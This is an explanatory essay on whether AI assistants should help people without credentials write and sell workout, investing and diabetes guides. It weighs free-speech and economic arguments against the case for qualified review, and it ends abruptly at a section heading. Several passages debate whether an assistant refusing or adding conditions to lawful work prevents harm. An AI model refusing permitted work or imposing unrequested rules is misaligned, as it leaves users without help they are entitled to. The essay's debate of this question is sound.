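# Should AI assistants help people sell expert advice they are not qualified to give?

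## The request, the seller and the buyer

An AI assistant is a general-purpose AI model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers users' requests. Some users ask it to write and format products they plan to sell online, such as workout plans, investing courses or health protocols. Some of these sellers have no training or licence in the field. People disagree about whether the assistant should help them, mainly because the seller collects the money while the customers, who never see the conversation, bear the consequences of following the advice.

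Three requests make the problem concrete.

- Request A comes from a hobby weightlifter with no certification, who wants a 12-week strength programme for beginners to sell for $29.
- Request B comes from a person with one year of trading experience, who wants a $499 investing course with a paid chat group in which they will name trades.
- Request C comes from a person who lowered their own blood sugar and now wants to sell a protocol for reversing type 2 diabetes, with individual coaching.

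Products similar to all three are already on sale. The website Calfkicker looked at an online shop called Victor Sterling, which sells four fitness products, including a twelve-week workout programme, for $12.99 to $19.99. Every cover image appears to be AI-made, and the shop has no page about its owner. Sellers on Whop, a marketplace for paid online communities, offer something similar to request B. They charge $50 to $200 a month for chat groups with daily trade ideas, and typically are not registered as financial advisers, according to *Whop Facilitates Unlicensed Financial Advice* by the investor-research firm Sacra. A book called "Reverse Type 2 Diabetes Naturally" appears in Indicator's investigation *A real doctor used a pseudonym to post viral health AI slop*.

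### The absent buyer

In each request, the seller is the assistant's user, who wants to sell the advice under their own name. The buyer pays for the advice and may act on it, but takes no part in the conversation with the assistant.

Suppose the lifter wanted the programme only for himself. The assistant could ask about old injuries and warn him that the deadlifts get heavy too soon. He could go ahead anyway, since it is his back, and if week three hurt, he could come back and say so. Very little of this applies once he sells the programme. He has no right to accept the risk for a buyer with a slipped disc, and the assistant can't ask that buyer about injuries. If the deadlifts are too heavy too soon, every buyer gets the same mistake, and any complaints go to the seller or to nobody, rather than to the assistant.

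The missing questions matter more with request C. A person who takes insulin and sharply cuts carbohydrates can develop dangerously low blood sugar unless someone adjusts the dose. An assistant advising a diabetic user can ask what medicines they take, but an assistant writing a protocol for sale can only include a warning, and the buyer who needs it may not read it.

Buyers can consent to taking advice from an amateur. They are mostly adults who choose to pay, and spending $29 on an amateur's plan is an ordinary choice. But the choice is only as good as the information behind it, and much of that information comes from a sales page that the assistant may also have written. A buyer who reads "I lift as a hobby and this is what worked for me" accepts a different risk from one who reads "certified strength coach". The Federal, an Indian news site, spoke to a follower of Yang Mun, an AI-generated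 Buddhist monk with millions of admirers on social media. She had decided to sign up for what he was offering, but the next morning a friend pointed out that he was AI-generated. "I was stunned," she said. "He looked and sounded so real."

### Three senses of "unqualified"

A person can be unqualified because they lack a legally required licence, a credential customary in the field, or the competence to judge whether the advice is right. Arguments about the three requests often go wrong because one person is talking about the licence and another about competence.

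A licence is permission from the state to do work that is illegal without it. A certification is a credential from a private or public body that the law does not require for the work. Gyms commonly want their trainers to hold a certification, but a trainer without one usually breaks no law, and the lifter in request A probably needs no licence to publish a workout plan in the United States. The trader's position is less clear because securities regulators distinguish between teaching people how markets work and telling paying members what to buy. The coaching in request C comes closest to work that states reserve for doctors and, in many places, dietitians. These rules vary from place to place.

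The three sellers are alike in lacking the customary credentials. The lifter has no trainer's certificate, the trader has nothing like the Chartered Financial Analyst charter, and the would-be diabetes coach has no diabetes educator's certificate.

Competence is harder to judge from outside and probably matters most to the buyer. The lifter may well have enough of it, since a sensible programme for a healthy beginner is fairly simple and an attentive amateur can learn what goes into one. His competence is weakest for buyers unlike him, such as someone who is sixty-five or has high blood pressure.

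The trader may not realise that one year of results is almost no evidence of skill. Suppose someone has the skill to beat the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with results that typically vary by 15 points either side of that average. Statisticians usually want an average to be at least two standard errors from zero before they rule out luck. The standard error here is 15 points divided by the square root of the number of years, so it takes 36 years to fall to 2.5 points, half of the 5-point edge. Even an honest trader therefore cannot know after one good year whether they have anything to teach.

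The seller in request C has seen only one case, their own. They can't easily tell which of several changes brought the number down, or whether it will stay down. Doctors tend to say "remission" rather than "reversal" because the number may rise again. One person's recovery also doesn't tell us much about a stranger who takes other medicines and has had the disease longer. The experience is real, and other patients may find an honest account of it useful, but it gives the seller little basis for calling what they did a "protocol".

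One of the three senses can apply without the others. The diabetes book in Indicator's investigation appeared under the name of "Dr. Kim Bado", a "Surgeon & Health expert" whose AI-generated videos had drawn tens of millions of views. The name was a pseudonym for a real physician, the head of obstetrics and gynaecology at a hospital in Saarland, Germany. He therefore holds a medical licence, but his specialty is not diabetes. A rule that required only a licence would allow his book, whose blurb promised a "doctor-approved roadmap". Neither his licence nor his use of a pseudonym shows whether the book's advice is any good.

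### General information and tailored advice

General information is addressed to anyone and does not apply a rule or treatment to one person's circumstances. Tailored advice is a recommendation that takes one identified person's circumstances into account. A book on diabetes contains general information, while a dietitian who reads a patient's glucose log and recommends a different breakfast gives tailored advice.

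Request A is general because every buyer gets the same twelve-week plan. It would become tailored if the lifter started adjusting the plan for buyers who email about sore knees, as sellers do when they want good reviews. Request C combines a general protocol with tailored coaching. The assistant could write a readable guide to what happened to the seller and still decline to script the coaching calls.

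The chat group in request B fits neither category well. A message that tells two hundred members to buy a particular share before noon is not tailored by the definition above, because it takes no account of anyone's savings or debts. But it is far more specific than a lesson on diversification, and it asks for action within hours. Sacra makes a similar point about the groups on Whop, where advice starts to look like paid guidance once it is frequent, specific and tied to securities. A member might then write that they have $8,000 and a baby due in March, and ask whether they should take the trade. If the seller answers, they have given tailored advice without planning to.

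### What the assistant contributes

"Help me make a course" can mean several different jobs, and a reason for or against helping with one may not apply to another.

The assistant may organise what the seller knows, or it may write the substance itself. In the first case, the lifter dictates the programme he has used, and the assistant turns it into weekly tables and clear English. The knowledge is his, and so are most of the errors, though the assistant may catch some. In the second case, the lifter types one line, and the assistant picks the exercises, the weights and the rate of progress, so it is effectively the author. The buyer may be better off, since a capable assistant can probably write a sounder beginner programme than many hobbyists can. But the seller cannot check the programme, and when a buyer writes in week five about a painful shoulder, the seller has to go back to the assistant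 for an answer.

Some people in the trade draw a line here themselves. Shane Larson, who sells digital products on the online shop Gumroad and publishes prompts for others who want to do the same, gives his rule in *The 2027 Gumroad Factory* as "Claude does the plumbing, you supply the proof". The course marketplace Udemy is stricter. Its *Course Quality Checklist* lets instructors use AI to support their expertise but not to replace it, requires them to disclose the use, and excludes courses that are entirely AI-generated. Both rules concern competence and neither requires a licence, so they would allow the lifter with his own programme but not the lifter with his one-line prompt.

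Writing sales copy is a separate task, and the copy can be deceptive even when the product is good. A deceptive claim is a statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable buyer about something that matters to the purchase. An earnings claim is a statement about how much money buyers have made or can expect to make, and request B creates an obvious temptation to include one. Creative Bloq's *Those notorious tai chi walking ads show AI is helping scammers* describes AI-made advertisements for "tai chi walking" that appear to lead to an app with a generic AI-generated strength and diet plan unrelated to tai chi. The plan might be harmless, but people still paid for something other than what they got, and some reviewers complained of charges above the advertised price.

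The last part of the package is the seller's biography, which is often the shortest text and may do the most to win the buyer's trust. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* shows how deliberately some marketers manufacture authority. It follows a creator who teaches others to promote supplements with AI-generated speakers. He recommends elderly-looking speakers because viewers think them wise, and speakers who look about 50 for customers of that age. A competitor's lawsuit alleges that the supplement company coached creators, some of whom used fictitious AI doctors; the company disputes that it directed them. People selling guides could easily use the same method. An assistant can truthfully write "has trained for ten years" for a lifter who has done so, but calling the same lifter a "strength coach and rehabilitation specialist" would give the buyer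 a false reason to trust the guide.

### The trade in AI-made guides

Producing such a guide now takes little effort. Maxam (2026), in *Developer turns his own eBook side hustle into an AI app*, reports on a tool that generates a full e-book from a short prompt in under ten minutes and brought in more than $130,000 in less than four months. Its developer had earlier made digital products with ChatGPT and the design program Canva. A marketing newsletter by Ryan Mattox, *Ever wondered what it takes to make money selling digital products?*, sets out a five-day schedule for a first e-book. On day one, the reader picks a problem they know well, such as weight loss or budgeting, and on day two they ask ChatGPT for the outline. The sales page for *The ChatGPT Hustle Blueprint* does not require such knowledge and promises that buyers can sell products without being an "expert".

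People who want to sell advice have often bought some themselves. *If this 22-year-old made $400,000 over the weekend, why can't I?* (Tom's Guide, July 2026) describes a flood of AI-generated millionaire stories on social media. Courses on how to join in can cost far more than the guides their students produce. *A Company That Made $50M Selling Side Hustle Courses* (Entrepreneur) reports that customers who complained about Publishing.com, which teaches people to make and sell AI-generated books, had typically spent $2,000. It also reports a federal investigation of the company. Someone who arrives with request A or B may already have spent money on a course and be in a hurry to earn it back.

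The best-documented product of 2026 is Yang Mun, the monk who deceived the follower quoted above. EBU Spotlight's *Yang Mun* traced his videos to Google's AI software through their watermark. His two Instagram profiles had 2.5 million and 1 million followers, and his website sold e-books on healing for $10 to $50. According to the site, one of these books has had more than 7,000 buyers, which would mean between $70,000 and $350,000 in sales if the figure is true. One page answers "Yes" to whether he is a real teacher and cites "years of practice". EBU Spotlight found no evidence that anyone with medical or spiritual qualifications was involved. Columbia News Service's *Millions found comfort in a Buddhist monk but he was never real* (2026) found comments under one of his January videos in which viewers thanked him for "educating" them.

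Something similar is happening with books on a larger scale, though the evidence is weaker. The Week's *that herbal remedy book in Amazon wishlist is likely 'written by AI'* (2025) reports that Originality.ai, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, examined over 500 herbal-remedy titles that appeared on Amazon between January and September 2025 and judged 82 per cent of them likely to be at least partly AI-written. I would treat the exact figure with some doubt, because detectors make mistakes and the company profits from alarm. The figure also measures only whether AI helped write the books, and an AI-written herbal guide can be accurate.

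AI may be reducing sales for some people who sell courses. Willison (2026) quotes an established creator of programming courses whose latest launch was on track to sell about a third of the usual number of copies, and who had heard from others of revenue falls of 50 per cent or more. The creator attributes this partly to worry about programming jobs and partly to assistants that tutor people directly. If that is right, it matters for requests A to C, because a buyer who could get a beginner strength programme free from an assistant must be paying for something else. That is partly convenience and presumably partly the belief that a person with relevant experience chose this plan and stands behind it. An unqualified seller is tempted to inflate that belief.

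Journalists look for fake monks and pseudonymous doctors, and they don't report on a hobbyist who sells forty copies of an honest PDF. Their reporting therefore shows that the deceptive trade exists and can reach millions of people, but we can't tell from it what share of sellers are deceptive or how often assistants get requests like A, B and C.

### Three views

One view is that the assistant should help as it would with any other lawful work, and leave the seller to obey the law and the buyer to decide what a hobbyist's plan is worth. Another is that when bad advice can harm people's health or savings, the assistant should write the advice itself only if a qualified person takes responsibility for it. A third is that the assistant should help with most of these requests on certain conditions, mainly that the content is sound, the sales page makes no deceptive claims, and buyers can see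 what experience the seller has and lacks.

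## The case for helping as with any lawful work

On this view the lifter's request is for ordinary commercial writing, like a cookbook or a business plan. The assistant writes the programme, edits the sales page and doesn't ask about certificates. It still won't invent a medical degree, because lying to customers about that is fraud.

AI executives often talk this way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that its staff use the phrase "Treat our adult users like adults". A month later he answered critics of a plan to allow erotic content by posting that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world", Fortune (2025) reported. But both times he made an exception for harm to other people, which would include harm to someone who buys the advice.

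In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) considered an incompetent physician and wrote that as long as he harms only his own patient, the matter is "simply a question of voluntary contract and exchange". An epidemic would be different because it would reach people who never agreed to the exchange. By that reasoning, a buyer who chose a hobbyist's plan agreed to the deal, and neither the state nor an AI assistant needs to protect them from it.

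### Lawful speech and lawful trade

Selling general advice without a credential is legal in most fields, and an assistant should help people with lawful writing unless something about the job itself counts against it. People without credentials have always written useful guides, so an assistant shouldn't refuse to write one just because the seller lacks a credential.

Couch to 5K, a nine-week schedule that takes non-runners to five kilometres, shows that an amateur can write a good plan. Its author, Josh Clark, worked in public television and had always hated running until he took it up after a bad breakup in his mid-twenties. He wrote the schedule for his mother and put it on the web in 1996. Millions of people have used it since, and Britain's National Health Service endorsed it. Clark calls it a programme for everyday people "written by an everyday person", and his inexperience may have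 helped. In the first week, users jog for only a minute at a time, which someone who remembered struggling as a beginner might well think of. Still, one famous success doesn't show how often amateurs write good plans, and Clark had his mother to try his out.

The main proponent of the free-speech argument is the Institute for Justice, an American public-interest law firm. It holds that speech keeps its constitutional protection when the speaker earns a living by it. Its attorney Sherman (2012) argued that the First Amendment does not contain the words "unless you get paid for it" or "unless it's individualized advice". The institute's *Occupational Speech* lists some of its clients, including tour guides whose cities required them to pass a test before working, and Mats Järlström, whom Oregon fined for "unlicensed" engineering after he suggested an equation for timing traffic lights. The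 Supreme Court moved some way towards the institute's position in March 2026, when it ruled 8–1 for a Colorado therapist, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). Three weeks later, however, the Court declined to hear two of the institute's own cases, as Suderman (2026) reported.

The right to publish limits only the government, however, and does not oblige a company to help anyone write. Defenders can reply that the reason for the right, that readers should judge advice for themselves, also applies to a company whose product much of the public uses to write. OpenAI makes a similar argument in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, so it tries to impose only the limits on intellectual freedom that it thinks are necessary.

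OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. It says the model should write the plan, and it counts dwelling on the need for an ethical justification first as a violation. Tobacco harms far more customers than strength programmes do, so helping the lifter looks like an easy case. The comparison works less well for the diabetes protocol in request C, because the model would be writing the product customers use rather than a plan for selling it.

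The premise that the work is lawful is safest for request A, general lessons on investing, and a written account of how one person lowered their blood sugar. Sherman's reading of the First Amendment would also protect the trader's chat group and the diabetes coaching, but a seller is bound by the law as courts apply it now.

### Who goes without

Requiring a credential reduces the number of people who can offer a service and raises its price, so some customers settle for something worse or go without. An assistant that refused to help sellers without credentials would privately impose such a requirement, often where no legislature has, and this would most hurt people who can't afford a professional.

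Friedman defends the economic premise by first distinguishing certification, such as the title of certified public accountant, from licensing. He thought certification met almost every worry about ignorant customers, because it gives them the information they lack. If they choose an uncertified practitioner "in full knowledge", he wrote, "that is our business". He tested this on medicine because the case for licensing is strongest there, and concluded that states should drop the licence even for doctors.

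Friedman had two main arguments against licensing. The first was that demands for licences come from the trade, and rarely from customers whom a practitioner has cheated. The trade usually ends up running the licensing board and has an interest in keeping newcomers out. After Hitler took power in 1933, many physicians fled Germany and Austria, yet the United States admitted no more foreign-trained physicians in the next five years than in the previous five. Friedman blamed a sudden tightening of the requirements. His second argument was that a fair measure of quality has to include the patients who get no care at all, because averaging only the care that people receive makes quality look better than it is.

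People still make these complaints. About one in four American jobs now requires a licence, according to Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise*. In the Nashua Telegraph's *Florida coach fights for her right to speak* (2022), the Institute for Justice points out that Florida requires a health coach to have a licence to give dietary advice but exempts dentists, podiatrists and optometrists, who don't need the nutrition training required of her.

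A recent AI version of the argument concerns New York bill S7263, which would stop companies from running chatbots that give "substantive" advice reserved for licensed professionals, as Yolin explains in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (2026). In Marginal Revolution's *Claude on NY's Senate Bill S7263* (2026), an economics blogger asked Claude about the bill, and Claude answered that a tenant with an eviction notice would face a choice of "AI advice versus no advice at all". Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* predicts that the bill would most burden people who represent themselves in court, and that lawyers could enjoy a windfall.

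Both of those pieces defend assistants giving advice directly to the people who need it. If the assistant refuses to help the lifter, his would-be customer can still ask it for advice, so the access argument is weaker for sellers than for users. It still has some weight, because many people won't think to ask, or won't stick to a plan that has no person behind it. A $29 programme saves money for someone who can't afford a trainer, but a $499 investing course doesn't obviously help someone who can't afford an adviser.

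Request C is harder. Diabetics without a doctor have the most to gain from a cheap protocol that works, but if it lowers their blood sugar too far, they have nobody to reduce their insulin.

Friedman also made an argument that supports the seller in request C. He wrote that most faith healers may be quacks, but that one in a thousand, or in many thousands, might produce "an important improvement in medicine". Something like this happened with diabetes. In 1969, Richard Bernstein, an engineer with type 1 diabetes, wanted a blood-sugar meter. The makers sold them only to doctors, so he got one through his wife, a psychiatrist. Medical journals rejected his articles on self-testing because he wasn't a doctor, and he went to medical school in his forties. Self-testing is now routine. But Bernstein was proposing a measurement, which any patient with a meter could check. And while odds of one in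 a thousand are a reason to let outsiders publish and experiment, they do little to justify helping the other 999 charge for coaching.

### Credentials the assistant can't check

An assistant has to rely on what the user types. If it asked for a certificate before helping, it would refuse the lifter who admitted he had none and help one who lied. Such a rule would do little for buyers and would encourage sellers to lie. OpenAI says more generally that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use".

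A check on sellers' qualifications that is meant to protect buyers could help deceive them. If a seller falsely tells the assistant that he is a certified coach, it will probably repeat the claim in the biography it writes for him, where buyers may see it.

Companies could verify more than they do. Altman announced that OpenAI would estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and might ask for an ID in some cases or countries. A company that can check an age could presumably check a licence, and American regulators publish registers of doctors and investment advisers, so a check is at least feasible for requests B and C. Defenders can answer that Altman accepted what he called "a privacy compromise for adults" to protect children, and that nobody should have to show documents to get help with a $29 workout plan.

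A check would also stop some people who know their subject. Carolina Journal's *North Carolina retiree strikes blow to new type of censorship*, also by the Institute for Justice, describes the case of Wayne Nutt, who worked as a chemical engineer for 45 years without needing a licence. The state's licensing board told him to stop writing or testifying about engineering.

All this shows that credentials are a poor test for an assistant to use, but it gives the assistant no reason to ignore what the draft says. If the deadlifts in a training plan get heavy too soon, the table contains that mistake regardless of who wrote it.

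### Another tool is a minute away

One argument for helping is that refusing prevents little harm. If one assistant refuses, the seller can paste the same request into another. The buyer then gets much the same guide, and an honest seller has lost some time.

People now have more AI tools to choose from. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Willison (2025) recalled a time when OpenAI had the only models worth using and San Francisco's values seemed to be "pushed on the entire world". He thought the growing number of model makers elsewhere had ended this. He also welcomed a statement by OpenAI's Joanne Jang that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create.

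"Someone else would help" can excuse almost anything, though. A forger could say it about fake passports, but forgery is wrong whether or not there are other forgers. The best reply is to concede this and narrow the claim. The availability of other helpers matters only when the work is otherwise acceptable and the only reason to refuse is to prevent harm.

Even within those limits, the claim that refusal achieves little needs an estimate. Suppose an assistant refuses to help a hundred people sell diabetes protocols, and ninety of them use another tool instead. The other ten protocols never go on sale, and if each would have had two hundred buyers, 2,000 fewer people follow one. If the hundred were selling beginner strength plans, the same refusals would mostly keep harmless products off the market. Refusal probably achieves least with the chat group in request B, because the trader can type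 the name of a share without an assistant.

The argument is stronger for request C. An assistant that helps can put the insulin warning on the first page, while a seller it turns away may end up using a tool that leaves the warning out. This depends on the other tools being worse and on their makers being willing to let them help, since a seller would have far fewer options if all the leading assistants refused.

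### Guesses and remedies

Whether a guide hurts anyone depends on who buys it and what they do with it. Courts, regulators, payment companies and reviewers can look at those facts after the sale, while the assistant has only a draft and must guess. Defenders would leave the judgement to those who can see what happened. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, argues similarly about AI laws in general, saying that existing laws already "provide remedies for unlawful conduct" without burdening everyone else's speech. Friedman also wanted practitioners to answer in court for fraud and negligence once licensing was abolished.

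One objection is that remedies arrive after the injury. Defenders reply that this is true of most things people buy, that the prospect of a lawsuit makes sellers careful beforehand, and that screening everything in advance would stop many good products along with the bad. That reply is usually fair for request A, where the typical harm is a wasted $29 or a sore back. Trading losses are larger, but money can in principle compensate for them. The reply is weaker when someone collapses from low blood sugar, because a refund can't undo that harm.

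The other objection is that many buyers never find out that the advice was bad. Someone who gets no stronger in twelve weeks tends to blame their own laziness. A member of the trading group can't tell bad advice from bad luck, and will leave a good review if the market rises. A buyer in request C may post a five-star review after a good month, then see their blood sugar rise again later.

Friedman answered that customers would rely on intermediaries, as shoppers rely on a department store to choose its stock. Online marketplaces could be such intermediaries, and a buyer can now also paste a seller's plan into an assistant and ask what is wrong with it. The number of buyers who do this is unknown, and those who trust the seller have less reason to check.

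His remedy also assumes that sellers have a lasting reputation to protect. He imagined large medical partnerships that would guard their reputations because they would be "long-lived and immobile." An anonymous online shop can close and reopen under another name within days, and a buyer who wins in court still has to find someone to collect from.

### What would have to be true

The view depends on several claims that evidence could overturn.

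- The seller may lawfully do the work without a licence. This is most doubtful for naming trades and for individual health coaching.
- Credentials say little about whether a general guide is any good. Friedman offered a history of the medical profession and, by his own description, a conjecture about what would have replaced it.
- Buyers who lose access to amateur guides would otherwise do without or do worse, rather than ask an assistant themselves.
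- Most sellers who meet a refusal get equally good help elsewhere.
- Buyers who come to harm usually notice, and can usually find a seller able to pay.
- Buyers know what they are buying. A supporter of the New York bill, writing in City & State (2026), argues that disclaimers on chatbots are already proving insufficient, and a line at the bottom of a sales page may do no better.

Someone who cares only about freedom of contract could hold the view without most of these claims. They would still need the last one, because Friedman left the choice to customers only if they make it "in full knowledge".

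## The case for requiring a qualified person

People who pay for advice often lack the knowledge to judge it, which Friedman's argument requires them to have. Someone who could judge a diabetes protocol would have little need to buy one. Supporters of a stricter rule conclude that when advice could damage a buyer's health or savings, an assistant should write it for sale only if someone qualified in the subject checks it and takes responsibility for it. The rule would not apply to a guide to growing tomatoes. When the rule applies and no reviewer is available, the assistant could still teach the seller about the subject or edit an account of the seller's own experience.

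### Why buyers can't judge advice

In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that nearly everything unusual about medicine as a business comes from uncertainty. Patients mostly buy information from a doctor, and a patient who knew enough to judge its value would already have it. They also can't test the treatment first. People learn which bread they like by buying it every week, but few have the same serious illness often enough to learn which treatment works.

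Patients rely on the doctor's training and on the understanding that the doctor will put their welfare ahead of a sale. Arrow called this obligation "part of the commodity the physician sells". He saw strict requirements for entering medicine as society's way of reducing patients' uncertainty about quality, but conceded that they also raise the cost of care.

The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how this kind of ignorance can ruin a market. He used the example of used cars, but his argument also applies to guides. Suppose a website sells 100 guides that look alike. Seventy are good and worth $40 to a buyer, and thirty are bad and worth $4. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay up to the average value, $29.20. The good authors need $25 a copy because they test their plans and answer emails, so they keep selling at this price.

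Now suppose a new tool makes guides so cheap to produce that thirty more bad ones appear. The average value drops to $23.38, below the $25 a good author would accept, so the good authors leave. Once buyers realise that only bad guides remain, they will pay only $4. Many of them would have paid $40 for a good guide, but they have no way to recognise one.

Akerlof's model ends with no sales. In dollar terms, cars might be worth anywhere from $0 to $2,000 to their owners and 50% more to buyers. At a price of $1,000, owners offer only the cars they value below $1,000. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price drops to $750, owners withdraw the best of those cars, and buyers again find the price too high, as they do at every lower price.

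The guide example depends on the new guides being bad. If the assistant made all sixty weak guides worth $20 each, the average value would be almost $31 and the good authors would stay. Akerlof's argument is therefore strongest when an assistant makes a guide look better without making the advice better.

Nutrition advice on social media may show a similar crowding out, although the experts there lose attention rather than sales. *Nutrition in the Influencer Era* (Shine and Minehan, 2026) classified 78.5 per cent of a sample of 1,000 posts by 100 popular influencers as misinformation. The researchers could verify nutrition qualifications for only 24 of the influencers. *Health Advice from Influencers Is So, So Bad* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that qualified experts are "often overshadowed by more prominent, yet less credible, voices". These figures don't show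 that the 24 gave better advice than the rest.

Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences among the remedies for markets where buyers cannot easily judge quality. A reviewer's name on a guide could serve the same purpose, provided buyers can see it and have reason to believe it.

### Good writing is no longer a clue

Muddled tables and a home-made cover used to give buyers a rough clue to a guide's quality. An excellent trainer may write badly, but a carefully made guide at least showed that someone had spent time on it. An assistant can now produce an equally polished guide in minutes.

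The best evidence comes from the freelance job site Freelancer.com. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before AI writing tools spread, a noticeably better-tailored application improved a programmer's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring took effort and predicted who would finish the job, but it stopped predicting this once the tools spread. In the paper's simulation of a market where employers learn nothing from written applications, they hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

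Employers did find other ways to judge applicants. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after it introduced a tool that writes cover letters. The correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52 per cent, while the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22 per cent. They found no change in overall hiring or job completion. Buyers of guides might likewise turn to reviews, but early reviews are less useful for judging a diabetes protocol than for judging a programmer, because a client can see whether code runs.

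People also have trouble telling who wrote medical advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI model had written an answer, and were right about half the time. The model was much weaker than today's, so telling the two apart is probably no easier now.

The requirement also matters for consent. Someone who asks an assistant about their own diet knows a machine is answering, but a buyer who sees a person's name on the cover reasonably assumes that person knows the material. If the lifter typed one line and sold the result, the buyer is relying on a machine's unchecked draft without having agreed to it. A clear notice on the sales page could fix the consent problem without a reviewer, but the buyer still wouldn't know whether the draft was sound.

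### The seller can't see the mistakes either

*Epistemic Trespassing*, by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019), is about experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Vitamin C manufacturers funded his campaign and made fortunes.

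Ballantyne gives two reasons why people like Pauling don't notice that they have gone wrong. First, skills often fail to carry over from one setting to another. Brazilian children who could do sums while selling corn in the street failed at similar problems on paper in a school setting. Second, people often need the same knowledge to recognise a right answer as to produce one, so those who know least may not realise how little they know. Psychologists call this the Dunning-Kruger effect and dispute how much of it is a statistical artefact. But a seller who has never heard that insulin can push blood sugar too low won't notice that a draft doesn't warn about it.

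Ballantyne was writing about scholars and set aside people with no technical field of their own. Levy and Varley's definition in *Mind the guardrails* fits sellers better, because it counts as a trespasser anyone who lacks expertise in a subject but gives an opinion based on their own assessment of the evidence. They think trespassing is justified more often than most philosophers allow, as long as the trespasser knows how and to whom to defer. The lifter who dictates a programme he has used for years is barely trespassing, at least when he writes for healthy beginners.

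Ballantyne suggests that people working outside their own field should work with someone from that field who can test their answers. This is close to requiring a qualified person. But he defines experts by their evidence and skill rather than their credentials, so his argument supports using a competent reviewer. It supports requiring a licence only to the extent that licences indicate competence.

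### One mistake in a thousand guides

Amateurs who use the same assistant may all make the same mistake, instead of the different ones they would make on their own. Suppose 1,000 people each write a diabetes guide and 5 per cent forget the insulin warning, which makes 50 dangerous guides. If they all use the same assistant instead, and there is a 2 per cent chance that it always leaves the warning out, the expected number of dangerous guides falls to 20. But a near certainty of about 50 dangerous guides has been replaced by a small chance that all 1,000 are dangerous. In that case, a buyer who compared several guides would find that they agreed, and would probably feel reassured.

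Economists and computer scientists call this kind of dependence on one system a monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgements would.

Using several assistants helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected from random choice. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

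Buyers who paste a guide into a second assistant to check it get a weaker check than they may think. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct. A human specialist is more likely to catch such a mistake, unless the specialist also pastes the guide into an assistant. But the company that makes the assistant can correct a known error once for every future guide, which nobody can do for 1,000 amateurs.

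### Someone with a licence to lose

Patients can sue a doctor who gives them dangerous advice, and an insurer will often pay if they win. A medical board can also take away the doctor's licence. Investment advisers in the United States must by law act in their clients' interest, and regulators can bar them from the business. Unlike the owner of an anonymous shop, a doctor who loses a licence can't simply start again, and may lose decades of income.

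A reviewer's signature would give buyers only part of this protection. Doctors owe their strictest duties to their patients, and someone who bought an e-book usually isn't one. A doctor's insurance also may not cover a guide checked for a stranger. Some sellers would find a doctor willing to sign anything for $100. The rule should therefore require a reviewer who is qualified in the subject, is named and accepts responsibility for the content. The gynaecologist who published a diabetes book under a pseudonym would fail the first two conditions.

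The assistant can't enforce these conditions by itself. A reviewer needs a draft, so the assistant has to give the seller one and trust them to get it checked. It can leave a space on the first page for the reviewer's name and registration number, which a buyer or an online marketplace could look up, but a dishonest seller can delete the space.

Shekar and colleagues hold the related view that companies should work with medical professionals when they use AI to deliver medical advice. Anthropic's usage policy already requires a qualified professional's review in some high-risk uses. Professional bodies appeal to expertise more generally. The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, in its *Nutrition Fact Check*, says that conflicting information makes it "more important than ever to rely on science and evidence-based expertise". That statement falls well short of asking assistants to turn sellers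 away, and dietitians have an obvious interest in being consulted.

### What the rule would cost

Friedman thought professions wanted licensing mainly to keep rivals out. Arrow agreed that doctors gain from restricted entry, but thought the public pressure behind it "must come from deeper causes". Akerlof warned that institutions that solve the problem of trust can also concentrate power. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises the question of who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. If the professions define them, they can claim subjects that outsiders understand just as well.

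Requiring a reviewer restricts sellers less than licensing does, because the hobbyist keeps the business and can choose among competing reviewers. A trainer who charges $75 an hour might check a twelve-week plan in two hours, for $150. That adds $3.75 a copy over forty sales, which the seller of a $29 guide can afford. It adds $30 a copy over five sales, more than the guide's price, so the rule would shut out the smallest sellers. A specialist's review of a diabetes protocol would cost far more.

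Many fields have no agreed qualification. Nobody can say who is qualified to approve a dating guide, and fitness has many competing certificates. Shine and Minehan found that many influencers cited credentials from unaccredited or commercial programmes, and Harrison Dupré mentions titles such as "cancer coach" and "clean eating expert". A rule that accepted any certificate would mostly benefit companies that sell certificates. Supporters of the requirement could limit it to fields where a recognised body sets the standard and can withdraw the credential, as in medicine, but that would exclude much of the fitness trade.

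### The three requests

A state can exclude unqualified people, certify the qualified ones or leave buyers to choose. Arrow thought the decision should depend on how hard it is for buyers to choose without help and how much harm a mistake does.

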